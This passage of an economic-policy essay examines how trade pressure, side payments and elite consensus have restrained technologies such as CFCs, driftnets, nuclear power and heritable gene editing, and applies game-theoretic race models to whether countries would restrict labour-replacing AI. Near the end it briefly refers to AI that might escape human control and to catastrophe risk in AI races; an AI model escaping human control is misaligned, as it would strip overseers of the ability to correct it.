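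Japan was probably going to abandon these matches anyway. Matches of all kinds made up about 1 per cent of its exports, half of its match industry already used the safer method, and Chinese boycotts and new factories in China and India were cutting into sales. Still, Osaka's manufacturers kept making them for 15 years after the treaty and stopped only when they were losing the Indian market. The import bans seem to have determined when they stopped.

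The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty against CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, applied the same kind of pressure more systematically. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. They also had to stop importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A country that stayed out could go on using the chemicals, but it would lose more of this trade as others joined.

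A little algebra shows how such a rule can draw countries in. Let *B* be what a country gains each year from the practice, *M* the value of full access to every foreign market for the products concerned, and *s* the members' share of those markets. The country does better to join when

sM > B, or s > B/M.

If the practice is worth 2 and full access to the market is worth 5, the country joins only once members account for more than 40 per cent of the market. Above that share, each country that joins gives the rest a stronger reason to follow. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett argues that the trade restrictions changed governments' incentives in roughly this way, because a country that would have preferred to let others bear the cost now did better inside the treaty.

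Trade restrictions alone did not persuade China and India to join the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Both had large home markets and wanted help paying for the change. In 1990 the protocol's members set up a fund of $160 million for its first three years, to rise to $240 million if both countries joined. Both had joined by 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the protocol's limits.

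Self-interest is probably the best explanation for why rich countries gave up CFCs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an American government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion by 2165, mainly because fewer people would die of skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. By the same estimate, the United States would have gained even if it had been the only country to cut CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Poorer countries used little of the chemicals and had less to spend on substitutes, so the treaty's trade rules and funding probably made more difference to them.

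Even so, some producers and traders evaded the ban on CFCs. Smugglers brought the gases into the United States in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them had been rising since 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air, wherever the factory is, but the work sold by a data centre full of AI copies carries no comparable trace.

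### The threat from one large buyer

Driftnets hang from floats and can stretch for 30 miles, catching dolphins, turtles and seabirds as well as fish. In the 1980s the fleets of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did most of the driftnet fishing on the high seas. When the United States pressed for a ban at the United Nations in 1989, Japan proposed a rival text that made any moratorium depend on further scientific study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driftnet Fishing Issue Still Tangled*. Two years later Japan still objected, in a document circulated at the United Nations, that an absolute ban would abandon the scientific approach everyone had agreed to.

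In December 1991, the UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (resolution 46/215) called on governments to halve driftnet fishing by the end of June 1992 and stop it by the end of that year. The resolution acknowledged that this would hurt communities that depended on the fishing, but it offered them nothing and had no provision for enforcement. All three fishing powers nonetheless agreed to abide by it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Adopts Global Drift-Net Ban* (1991).

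Japan sold a good deal of fish to the United States and had to consider the threat of an import ban. Under a 1971 law, the president could bar fish from a country whose fleet undermined international conservation agreements. In 1992 Congress also let the government impose sanctions on countries that broke the UN ban and close American ports to their ships. Salem Press' *Great Events from History* treats the 1992 law as a response to countries that ignored the UN ban. That law came too late to explain why Japan agreed in 1991, but it gave Japan a reason to keep its word.

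Japan gave up little by ending driftnet fishing. Driftnets supplied a small part of its catch and a negligible part of its income, and many of the boats fished for squid, which can also be caught with hooks and lines. South Pacific governments had already ended driftnetting in their region before the UN's deadline. Even so, Japan probably would not have stopped in 1992 without outside pressure, since it had argued for delay until a few weeks before the vote.

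The American government was slower to confront Italy, an ally. Italian boats kept using driftnets in the Mediterranean for years, and the government formally named Italy as a violator in 1996 only after environmental groups had won a court order. Chinese ships also broke the rules. In May 1993 the US Coast Guard caught two with driftnets south of Alaska and ordered them home. According to the IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, later UN resolutions noted substantial progress but also continuing violations.

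African governments responded to Europe's opposition to genetically modified (GM) food because Europe was a large buyer, although it had not asked them for anything. European consumers and supermarkets disliked GM food, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2002, with millions of its people short of food, Zambia refused American GM maize. Its government cited health concerns but also feared that farmers might plant the grain and lose their sales to Europe. Until 2008, South Africa was the only African country that grew GM crops commercially.

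The possible gains were substantial. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent on average, with larger gains in developing countries. Individual farmers might have noticed the difference, but most African countries had no GM industry to defend, and the people who would have benefited did not yet know that they would.

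The fear about exports was also partly mistaken. Coffee, cocoa, tea and cut flowers make up much of what African farmers sell to Europe, and nobody sells GM versions of the first three. Gruère and Sengupta (2009), in *Biosafety Decisions and Perceived Commercial Risks*, found that supermarkets' GM-free standards influenced governments in developing countries, sometimes because officials misjudged how much trade was at risk. Robert Paarlberg, in *Starved for Science* (2008), gives more weight to European aid agencies and campaigners, who helped African governments write strict rules. Ministers with their own doubts about GM food may have used exports as a convenient argument. Several governments have since changed their policies. Nigeria, for example, approved GM cotton in 2018 and GM cowpea, a local food crop, in 2019.

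Growers in the Americas took little notice of European opinion. Europe's livestock farms need about 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, and they buy most of it from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where nearly the whole crop is GM. European governments could be selective about maize from Zambia, but their farmers had no other source of soya on that scale.

### The price of membership

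Lithuania gave up more, relative to its size, than any other target in the table except perhaps Brazil. Its Ignalina plant had two reactors of the type that exploded at Chernobyl and supplied about 70 per cent of the country's electricity. The European Union made closure a condition of membership. Lithuania joined in May 2004, and it shut one reactor at the end of that year and the other at the end of 2009. On similar terms, Slovakia closed two older Soviet-designed reactors and Bulgaria closed four.

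The governments closed their reactors reluctantly. In 2002, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had praised the upgrades to two of the Bulgarian reactors, but Bulgaria closed them on 31 December 2006, the day before it joined the EU. In a Lithuanian referendum in 2008, nearly nine out of ten voters wanted to keep the second reactor running for longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count. In January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Slovakia's gas, the Slovak government announced that it would restart a closed reactor, but then decided against it.

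The countries kept their promise after joining because the EU still had leverage over them. The closure dates were part of the accession treaties, so the European Commission could take a member that missed them to court. The Commission also controlled the aid. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2016 that the EU would have spent €3.8 billion on the three closure programmes by 2020, against a total cost of at least €5.7 billion.

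The reactors would have closed eventually anyway, because in 1994 Lithuania had agreed not to replace the pressure tubes that limited each reactor's life, in return for a Western grant for safety improvements. The EU therefore probably brought the closures forward by some years, perhaps a decade or more. But the reactors were still working when they closed, and Lithuania went from exporting electricity to importing more than half of what it used. Some of the imports came from Russia, which still ran Chernobyl-type reactors. In 2020 Belarus, which had no prospect of EU membership, started up a new Russian-built plant about 50 kilometres from Vilnius.

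### Would the same levers work on labour-replacing AI?

In most of these cases, the practice was worth less to the target country than what the country stood to lose. A few thousand fishers mattered less to Japan than access to the American market, and Lithuania expected EU membership to be worth more than cheap electricity. The inequality used for CFCs gives a rough limit to such pressure. If a practice is worth more than all of a country's foreign trade, *B* exceeds *M*, and no coalition is large enough to make the country stop.

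Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, estimate that the United States would lose between 2 and 8 per cent of its income if it stopped trading altogether. The IMF's high estimate of the American gain from ten years of AI adoption is 5.4 per cent. If the loss from ending all trade were 8 per cent, countries that accounted for just over two thirds of the trade could outweigh the AI gain by cutting it off, but if the loss were 2 per cent, even a total embargo would not be enough. In the example of the wage earner and the shareholder, permitting copies raised the income left over for people by 160 per cent, a gain that no trade penalty could outweigh unless it also interfered with the copies themselves.

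Small countries that sell most of their AI copies' work abroad are far more exposed to outside pressure. If their customers acted together, as the members of the Berne treaty did against white phosphorus matches, the copies would hardly be worth running. But the customers would first have to identify which work the copies had done, which is harder than testing a match for white phosphorus.

Countries gave way much more easily when they had a good substitute. Refrigerator firms switched to other coolants, and although many of Osaka's match makers closed, Japan could still export safety matches from Kobe. The closest substitutes for labour-replacing AI are human workers and software that helps them. In the earlier example, a firm that went back to people would pay five times as much for the same work. Better tools for human workers would narrow the gap, but a country that gave up AI able to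 do the whole job for less would have no substitute comparable to safety matches. Lithuania gave way without a good substitute, but its electricity became more expensive and it needed a great deal of EU money.

Side payments worked when the sums were modest. The enlarged ozone fund came to about 12 cents for each person in China and India. Others would have to pay the wage earner's country $16 million a year, more than its entire former income, to compensate it fully for forgoing its copies. If ten countries with that same former income shared the payment, each would give up 16 per cent of its income, about nine times the share that Britain lost over the slave trade. With a hundred such countries, the share would fall to 1.6 per cent. But a second country with the same software could then threaten to permit copies and ask for the same payment.

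Offers of membership have a related weakness. The EU could offer Lithuania a share in a market far richer than its own. But a group of countries that had all renounced labour-replacing AI would have less to offer each year, relative to what a permitting country could earn outside the group. Before long, other countries might want to join the permitting country instead.

Pressure also depended on an enforcer that stayed stronger than its target. Britain kept up its campaign for sixty years, and Brazil's navy never came close to matching Britain's. At the growth rates used earlier, 20 per cent a year for the permitting country and 3 per cent for its opponent, a permitting country with an economy one fifth the size of its opponent's would catch up in about ten and a half years. The opponent could permit the copies itself to keep its lead, but it would then give up its case against them. If it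 kept its ban, it would fall behind much faster than Britain did by losing its sugar trade.

In almost every case, the target was weaker than the governments pressing it. France and the United States successfully resisted British searches, and China and India joined the ozone treaty only after winning money and extra time. The countries closest to building labour-replacing AI today are more like those four than like Lithuania. Pressure seems more likely to work on a small country that has not yet built an industry around such AI, just as Zambia had not built one around GM maize. The main effect could then be to concentrate the technology in countries too strong to threaten, and other countries might keep buying from them, much as European farmers keep buying American soya.

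## Why do countries often restrict the same technology without being forced?

No country is known to have passed a law that expressly allows cloned or gene-edited babies, even though nobody has used a navy to enforce a ban on them or threatened their makers with an import boycott. This convergence is the strongest evidence against the claim that one country permitting a technology defeats every other country's ban. If that claim held for every valuable technology, some government should have expressly allowed such babies by now.

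### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly permitted it. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant as saying that still no country allowed it.

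Treaties only partly explain why countries restrict the same technology. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022), the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention bans heritable gene editing in the 29 countries that have ratified it. The United States, China and Britain have not ratified it. The United Nations adopted a declaration on cloning in 2005, but it was non-binding and 34 countries voted against it.

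Many observers expected China to depart from other countries' restrictions on heritable gene editing. In November 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in Shenzhen. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years for illegal medical practice, and the government then extended Article 336 of the criminal code to cover the implantation of edited or cloned human embryos (BioEdge, *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*). In 2024 a national guideline also barred clinical research on heritable editing. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports from a talk by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely that He Jiankui has since left prison and returned to gene editing, but without government support.

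China gave up little of immediate value by banning clinical research in germline genome editing. A child born from an edited embryo today would start work in the 2040s, and nobody has shown that editing would make that child a better worker or soldier. Under the guideline, supervised clinical research could still be considered once the risks are understood, safety is addressed and there is "broad social consensus", according to Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*.

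Private investors are already testing the consensus elsewhere. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, has raised tens of millions of dollars for research on editing embryos to prevent hereditary disease, according to Louisa Ghevaert Associates' *Preimplantation embryo gene editing* (2025). Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency firm Coinbase.

### Hanson's account of elite consensus

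In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), Hanson argues that dozens of supposedly competing countries have similar regulations because influential people around the world talk to each other, form a consensus and press their authorities to follow it. Regulators rarely resist, because they are blamed far more for a failure if they did something different from other regulators. Hanson compares this to bands of foragers, who gossiped about a problem until they agreed, after which anyone who ignored the agreement lost status.

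An example with invented numbers illustrates a regulator's incentives. Suppose a new technology has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A regulator who permits it gets credit worth 1 if all goes well. After a disaster, the regulator gets blame worth 100 if every other country had banned the technology, but only 30 if many had permitted it. The expected value of permitting it is therefore 0.98 − 2, or about −1, if no other country does, and 0.98 − 0.6, or about +0.4, if many do. Universal prohibition and widespread permission can therefore both last, because each regulator is better off doing what the others do. The country's gains from the technology affect the decision only if somebody gives the regulator credit for them.

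This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's 1994 view that some country would develop uploads whatever the rest decided. His prediction is plausible if governments choose independently, like the 20 in the earlier example, which had only a 36 per cent chance of all keeping their bans. But suppose a worldwide consensus against the technology has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, and each country has a 99.5 per cent chance of keeping its ban while it does. If the consensus collapses, all the bans end. Each country's chance of keeping its ban falls from 95 per cent to just under 90, but the chance that all 20 keep theirs rises to 81 per cent.

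These bans are stable, but they can all fail together. Hanson observes that policy has varied far more over time than between countries, and nuclear power policy is now changing in the way he describes. In December 2023 more than 20 countries backed a goal of tripling nuclear capacity by 2050, and in 2025 Belgium repealed its phase-out law.

Hanson could defend both of his views by saying that a ban may last for decades but still only delay the technology. He also thinks the habit of consensus grew as people came to feel rich and safe, and expects it to decline in a world of ems. A rival that doubled its output every year would presumably make other governments feel much less safe.

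Some of his examples are weaker than he suggests. He writes that nearly all nations copied the American government's takeover of the radio spectrum in the 1920s, but Britain had required licences for wireless since 1904. He also cites the spread of lockdowns in early 2020 as a dramatic case of worldwide coordination, although Sweden avoided a general lockdown.

### Other explanations

Pressure from great powers may explain some of the apparent consensus. Hanson concedes this about nuclear power, because the technology is so close to that of nuclear weapons. Pressure is a poor explanation for restrictions on cloning, which no great power has tried very hard to suppress abroad.

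The economist John Nye suggested to Hanson that later regulators imitate the first ones. Only a few nations can pursue a new technology at the start, so their rules become the standard, and cautious officials elsewhere hesitate to defy it. But if the first country to write detailed rules for labour-replacing AI permits it, officials elsewhere could copy its licensing rules instead of a ban.

When a technology is expensive to adopt, the number of countries that ban it exaggerates how much they have converged. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power by a research group that studies the prospects for AI, lists Georgia and Uruguay among the countries where nuclear power is illegal. Each has fewer than four million people and might never have built a reactor anyway. We can learn little from the number of bans without knowing how many of those countries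 could have used the technology.

Governments may also restrict the same technology because they agree about its risks. One reader replied to Hanson that rules in most industries move towards best practice. Aviation is a plausible example, since regulators everywhere can study the same crashes. Hanson answers that many common policies look wrong on close inspection, and that regulators sometimes change course together without strong new evidence. But agreement about the risks seems a good explanation for restrictions on heritable editing. The technique can make unintended changes to DNA, so a careful regulator would refuse it today even if nobody else did. A consensus based on that risk should weaken as the technique becomes safer.

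### What did countries give up?

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has looked for cases in which somebody could expect to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it would harm others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

In his estimate for American nuclear power, a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, moves from coal to reactors built under lighter rules. At $20 per megawatt-hour, the saving would be $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. The estimate depends heavily on replacing coal, which by 2022 supplied only about a fifth of American electricity. If the reactors replaced gas, the direct saving would be marginal and cleaner air would prevent only about 2,000 deaths a year.

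The United States never banned reactors, but its Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety rules, sometimes during construction, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Germany and Italy openly made political decisions to give up nuclear power. No outside body demanded that they close their plants, whereas the EU did demand closure from Lithuania. Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a referendum after Chernobyl, and 94 per cent rejected a revival after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Germany also decided to close its plants after Fukushima. By one estimate that AI Impacts cites, closing half of them added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths each year. The benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, was $0.2 billion.

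France, meanwhile, was getting 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, having committed itself to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis without a parliamentary debate. China and India have many reactors under construction. Nuclear power is therefore evidence that a country can forgo a useful technology for decades, but weak evidence that countries all make the same choice. Italy's ban did not end its use of nuclear power, because it could import electricity from France.

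Geoengineering here means spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, assuming the risks are much smaller than those of climate change. A large country acting alone would gain only around $10 billion a year, since most of the benefit would go to other countries.

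Until 2006, climate scientists treated solar geoengineering as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. As of March 2023, researchers had attempted two outdoor experiments since 2010, and environmental groups and sceptical scientists had helped to prevent both. Such opposition hinders deployment too, because governments will not deploy a method without the risk measurements that these experiments would provide.

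In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a trial vaccine and then expose them to the disease instead of waiting for natural infections. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that such trials could have delivered Covid vaccines two months sooner. It spreads a published estimate of the pandemic's cost to the United States, $10–22 trillion, evenly over 25 months, so two months come to $0.8–1.8 trillion and roughly 100,000 lives. Comparing deaths before and after vaccination gives a much lower figure of 20,000 lives.

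Even the two months may be optimistic. The estimate assumes preparations could have finished by July 2020, but according to the same study they normally take 12–18 months, or eight at best. Eight months from March 2020 ends in November, when Pfizer announced the results of its ordinary trial. Still, 38,000 people in 166 countries had volunteered, so a lack of volunteers did not cause the delay. Ethics boards had to approve the trials, and a board is criticised for approving a study that goes wrong but rarely shares the credit for one that succeeds. These incentives, which Hanson describes, were strong enough to slow a technology that might have brought the drug companies billions of dollars.

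AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them and don't share in the gains. Scientists have unusual influence early on, including across borders. Restrictions on use also slow development, because developers normally learn to make a product cheaper and safer by making more of it. The main uncertainty is whether anyone could have captured the value of the technologies that were held back, since a power company that replaces coal, for example, earns nothing from the resulting improvement in people's health.

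These cases also call for caution because in none of them did holding back let a rival gain a decisive lead. Geoengineering by one country would have cooled its rivals too, and French electricity never threatened German security. When countries raced for prestige over Covid vaccines, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did.

### How long can ordinary institutions hold a technology back?

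In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger responds to writers who thought that a long halt to AI would require a world government or a police state. He points to the United States, which built no new nuclear plants from 1978 until 2023 because a regulator made reactors too expensive. The economy grew through other industries, though someone who learned of the halt in advance might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. Heninger thinks a similarly uneventful future is plausible for AI.

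He argues that invention depends on a few places that combine educated people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, so research does not simply move abroad. If regulation crushes one of these clusters, another seldom replaces it. Even the countries that kept building reactors use designs developed before 1970, and China's experimental molten-salt reactor descends from one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. Most of the pauses he has found lasted about 50 years. He thinks that to last longer, an institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping.

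Heninger was answering Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, which gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end. Barnett therefore did not dismiss ordinary regulation, but he doubted that it could hold for much longer than that, because governments cannot even abolish tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban would gain far more than a tax haven does.

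Falling costs are central to Barnett's argument. If a ban on chipmaking made computing 11 times as expensive, but its price then halved every two to three years, it would return to its original price in seven to ten years. Better software would shorten this period. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halved every nine months. If both trends continued, the ban would lose its effect in about two years. Heninger replies that the trends would not continue, because money and talent would leave a field that governments had closed.

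One reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* also objected that a nuclear plant takes six to eight years to build and longer to pay for itself, whereas a firm can train and deploy an AI system within a year. Politicians find it easier to restrict something whose benefits would arrive after they have left office. Another reader listed failed bans, including those on alcohol, drugs and pirated music, and noted that people can make or copy all of these cheaply and in secret. The essay *We're Not Ready* warns that if only some countries paused AI, many researchers might go to the others. Heninger answers that governments can regulate people as well as places, and that American prosecutors often pursue people who work abroad.

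A more serious difficulty is that, in his view, regulation prevents invention much more easily than copying. A permitting country that already runs labour-replacing AI has done the inventing and has shown everyone else that the technology works, so his cases are most relevant before any country reaches that point.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that the right test is technologies with no substitute, above all nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They reject nuclear power as a test because coal and gas do nearly the same job at a similar price. Human cloning, they say, would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They conclude that governments may delay a technology with quick and overwhelming benefits but cannot forgo it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate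 all work, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that they ignore the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together.

Nuclear weapons are only partly an example of countries restricting a technology without being forced. About ten countries have them, many fewer than could build them. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned (*Paths Untaken*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). But treaties, alliances and American pressure contributed to this restraint, so it was hardly unforced, and the strongest military powers kept their weapons. If labour-replacing AI followed this pattern, most capable countries would forgo it and a few great powers would not.

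Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of technological delay or restraint, many of which still need proper study, and he is cautious about applying them to AI. Past restraint was easier where a technology needed many years of work with no profitable product along the way, where one institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it. AI firms, by contrast, have been selling products for years, and several compete.

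### Would labour-replacing AI meet the same resistance?

The table compares this section's technologies on the features that seem to have made restraint easier. Its last row assumes that the AI can do whole jobs.

| Technology | Advantage over rivals | Time until it pays | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Small | Over six years | Gas, coal, renewables |
| Geoengineering | None, since it cools everyone | Months to years | Cutting emissions |
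| Challenge trials | A vaccine slightly sooner | Months | Ordinary trials |
| Heritable editing | Unproven | Over 20 years | Screening embryos |
| Emulation-like AI | Possibly very large | A year or two | Human workers, at a higher cost |

The American nuclear estimate of $16 billion a year is less than 0.1 per cent of the country's output. The IMF's high estimate for ten years of ordinary AI adoption, 5.4 per cent, is more than 50 times as large. In the example of the wage earner and the shareholder, income rose by 160 per cent. A government that knew it was giving up that much would have a far stronger reason to break with the consensus than Italy had over reactors.

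Governments may not know how much growth they would forgo by banning labour-replacing AI. In a 2023 reply to a reader, Heninger guessed that policymakers expected powerful AI to add perhaps one percentage point to annual growth. An economy that grew by 4 per cent a year instead of 3 would be about a fifth larger after 20 years, and governments might forgo that if they disliked the technology enough. But once a country that permitted it grew by 20 per cent a year, its neighbours could see the gain without relying on a forecast. Countries are therefore most likely to converge on a ban before anyone has used the software at scale.

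The military value of labour-replacing AI makes voluntary restraint even less likely. Nobody has cloned an army's best soldiers, but the army would have to wait about 18 years to use the clones, whereas copies of an AI engineer could start designing weapons immediately. Germ weapons are a bad precedent, because the Soviet Union signed a treaty against developing them and kept developing them in secret.

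AI would be harder to develop in secret as long as it needs large data centres and chips that only a few companies can make. Only a few countries have to agree, which ought to help a consensus hold, but they are also each other's main rivals. An inspector who found a data centre might still struggle to tell what it was doing. AI Impacts points out that a half-built reactor is easy to recognise, but a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

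Job loss probably does not provoke the moral reaction that cloning does. The Pew Research Center surveyed people in 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020. A median of about eight in ten said that editing a baby's genes to make it more intelligent was a misuse of technology. Only about four in ten said that using robots to automate jobs had been mostly bad for society, and slightly more said it had been good. Those answers predate today's AI, and someone who accepts factory robots may feel differently about software that could do every job.

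More recent opinion varies widely between countries. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in 2025 about the growing use of AI in daily life, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited. The share was about half in the United States and Italy, but only 16 per cent in South Korea. People can also be concerned about AI in general without supporting a ban, especially one that would make their country poorer than its neighbours.

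A frightening accident might produce a consensus for restricting AI even if job loss had not, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did against nuclear power in some countries. But the resulting rules would target dangerous AI, and might still allow AI that only replaces workers. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes such a regime. Governments would cap the computing power used for training, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research into more capable systems. Firms could keep running existing AI, because it is not catastrophically dangerous. If AI that can do a lawyer's whole job arrived before the regime began and seemed safe, its owners could keep making copies of it.

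## How does a race change each country's willingness to hold back?

The few countries that could build labour-replacing AI soon are each other's main rivals, so a government considering restrictions has to guess what the others will do. In the earlier payoff model, a neighbour had already permitted the technology, and a government chose whether to copy, tolerate or prevent that decision. When two governments decide at the same time, the outcome depends on what each expects of the other and how much each cares about its own displaced workers.

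### Two games between the same countries

Suppose two similar countries can each permit or restrict labour-replacing AI (all figures are invented). If both restrict it, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one permits it, that country gains 5 from faster growth and a lead over its rival, while the other loses 6, mainly because it becomes the weaker of the two. If both permit it, neither has a lead and each gains only 2.

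Permitting also does 4 units of harm to a country's own wage earners. Restricting while the rival permits does 1 unit, because the rival's copies take over some export work. Each government multiplies this harm by a political weight, *w*. If *w* is 1, a dollar a worker loses counts as much as a dollar a shareholder gains. The payoffs are then as follows, with A's first.

| *w* = 1 | B restricts | B permits |
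|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 0, 0 | −7, 1 |
| A permits | 1, −7 | −2, −2 |

The race between countries A and B is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by permitting labour-replacing AI whether B restricts it (1 rather than 0) or permits it (−2 rather than −7). B faces the same payoffs, so both permit it and get −2, although both would get 0 if they both restricted it.

Now suppose wage earners in both countries organise, and both governments count the harm double.

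| *w* = 2 | B restricts | B permits |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 0, 0 | −8, −3 |
| A permits | −3, −8 | −6, −6 |

The countries are now playing an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma. If B restricts, A prefers to restrict too. If B permits, A still prefers to permit, because falling behind would be worse. Each government will therefore restrict if it is sure enough that the other will. With these numbers, the probability it needs is

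p > (8 − 3w) / (3 + w),

which is 40 per cent when *w* is 2 and 78 per cent when *w* is 1.5. The weight determines which game the two governments are in.

| Weight on wage earners' losses | What each government does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Permits, and prefers that both do |
| 0.5 to 1.25 | Permits whatever the other does (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 1.25 to 2.67 | Restricts if sure enough of the other (assurance game) |
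| Above 2.67 | Restricts whatever the other does |

Wage earners may gain nothing from political influence in only one country. If A counts the harm double and B does not, B permits labour-replacing AI whatever A does, and A's best reply is to permit it too. A's wage earners would have persuaded their own government without getting their ban. They would need B's wage earners to be nearly as influential as they are, and they cannot vote in B.

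### Which game are the great powers playing?

Writers on AI disagree about how a race changes each country's willingness to hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, is pessimistic, and a 2026 blog post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes it. Like most of the literature on AI races, both are about AI that might escape human control, so their conclusions apply only partly to unemployment.

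*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) models two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both states. If the states think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the benefit of winning, the only stable outcome is a race. If they think the harm would be greater, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other does. If they think it would be greater still, both pause unconditionally. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

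The damage from a catastrophe therefore has much the same effect as the weight *w* in the tables. In this model, a pause is also easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage, or when there is more doubt about whether anyone can build the technology at all. A pause is harder when the sides are nearly equal, because each then has the most to gain from a sprint.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because concern about superintelligence is rising. Their evidence is largely open letters, expert statements and opinion polls, which show what researchers and voters think but reveal little about defence ministries' estimates. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Their demonstration that a pause can serve a state's interest is more convincing than their claim that one is becoming more plausible.

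### Racing to the precipice

The games above allow only two choices, but a government can permit AI with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care competing teams would take. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first.

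The winner succeeds with probability *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a rival, where *e* is the enmity between them. Failure is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. If *e* is 0, nobody minds who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. To overtake, it must choose a safety level just below s − D, which would be worth about s − D to it. The follower therefore undercuts the leader when

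s − D > (1 − e)s, or s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses D/e, capped at 1. A lead of 0.2 gives the following results.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the middle row, if the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by standing aside and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, both options would be worth 0.2, and the follower would gain nothing by taking fewer precautions. Doubling the lead would double the leader's safety to 0.8. With no lead at all, neither team would take any precautions.

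Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over races in which each team's capability is random, and varied what the teams know. The next table gives the results of their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
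| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win it. Knowing only their own capability can be safer or more dangerous than knowing everyone's. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only up to 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent when they know everyone's.

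Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range up to 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five.

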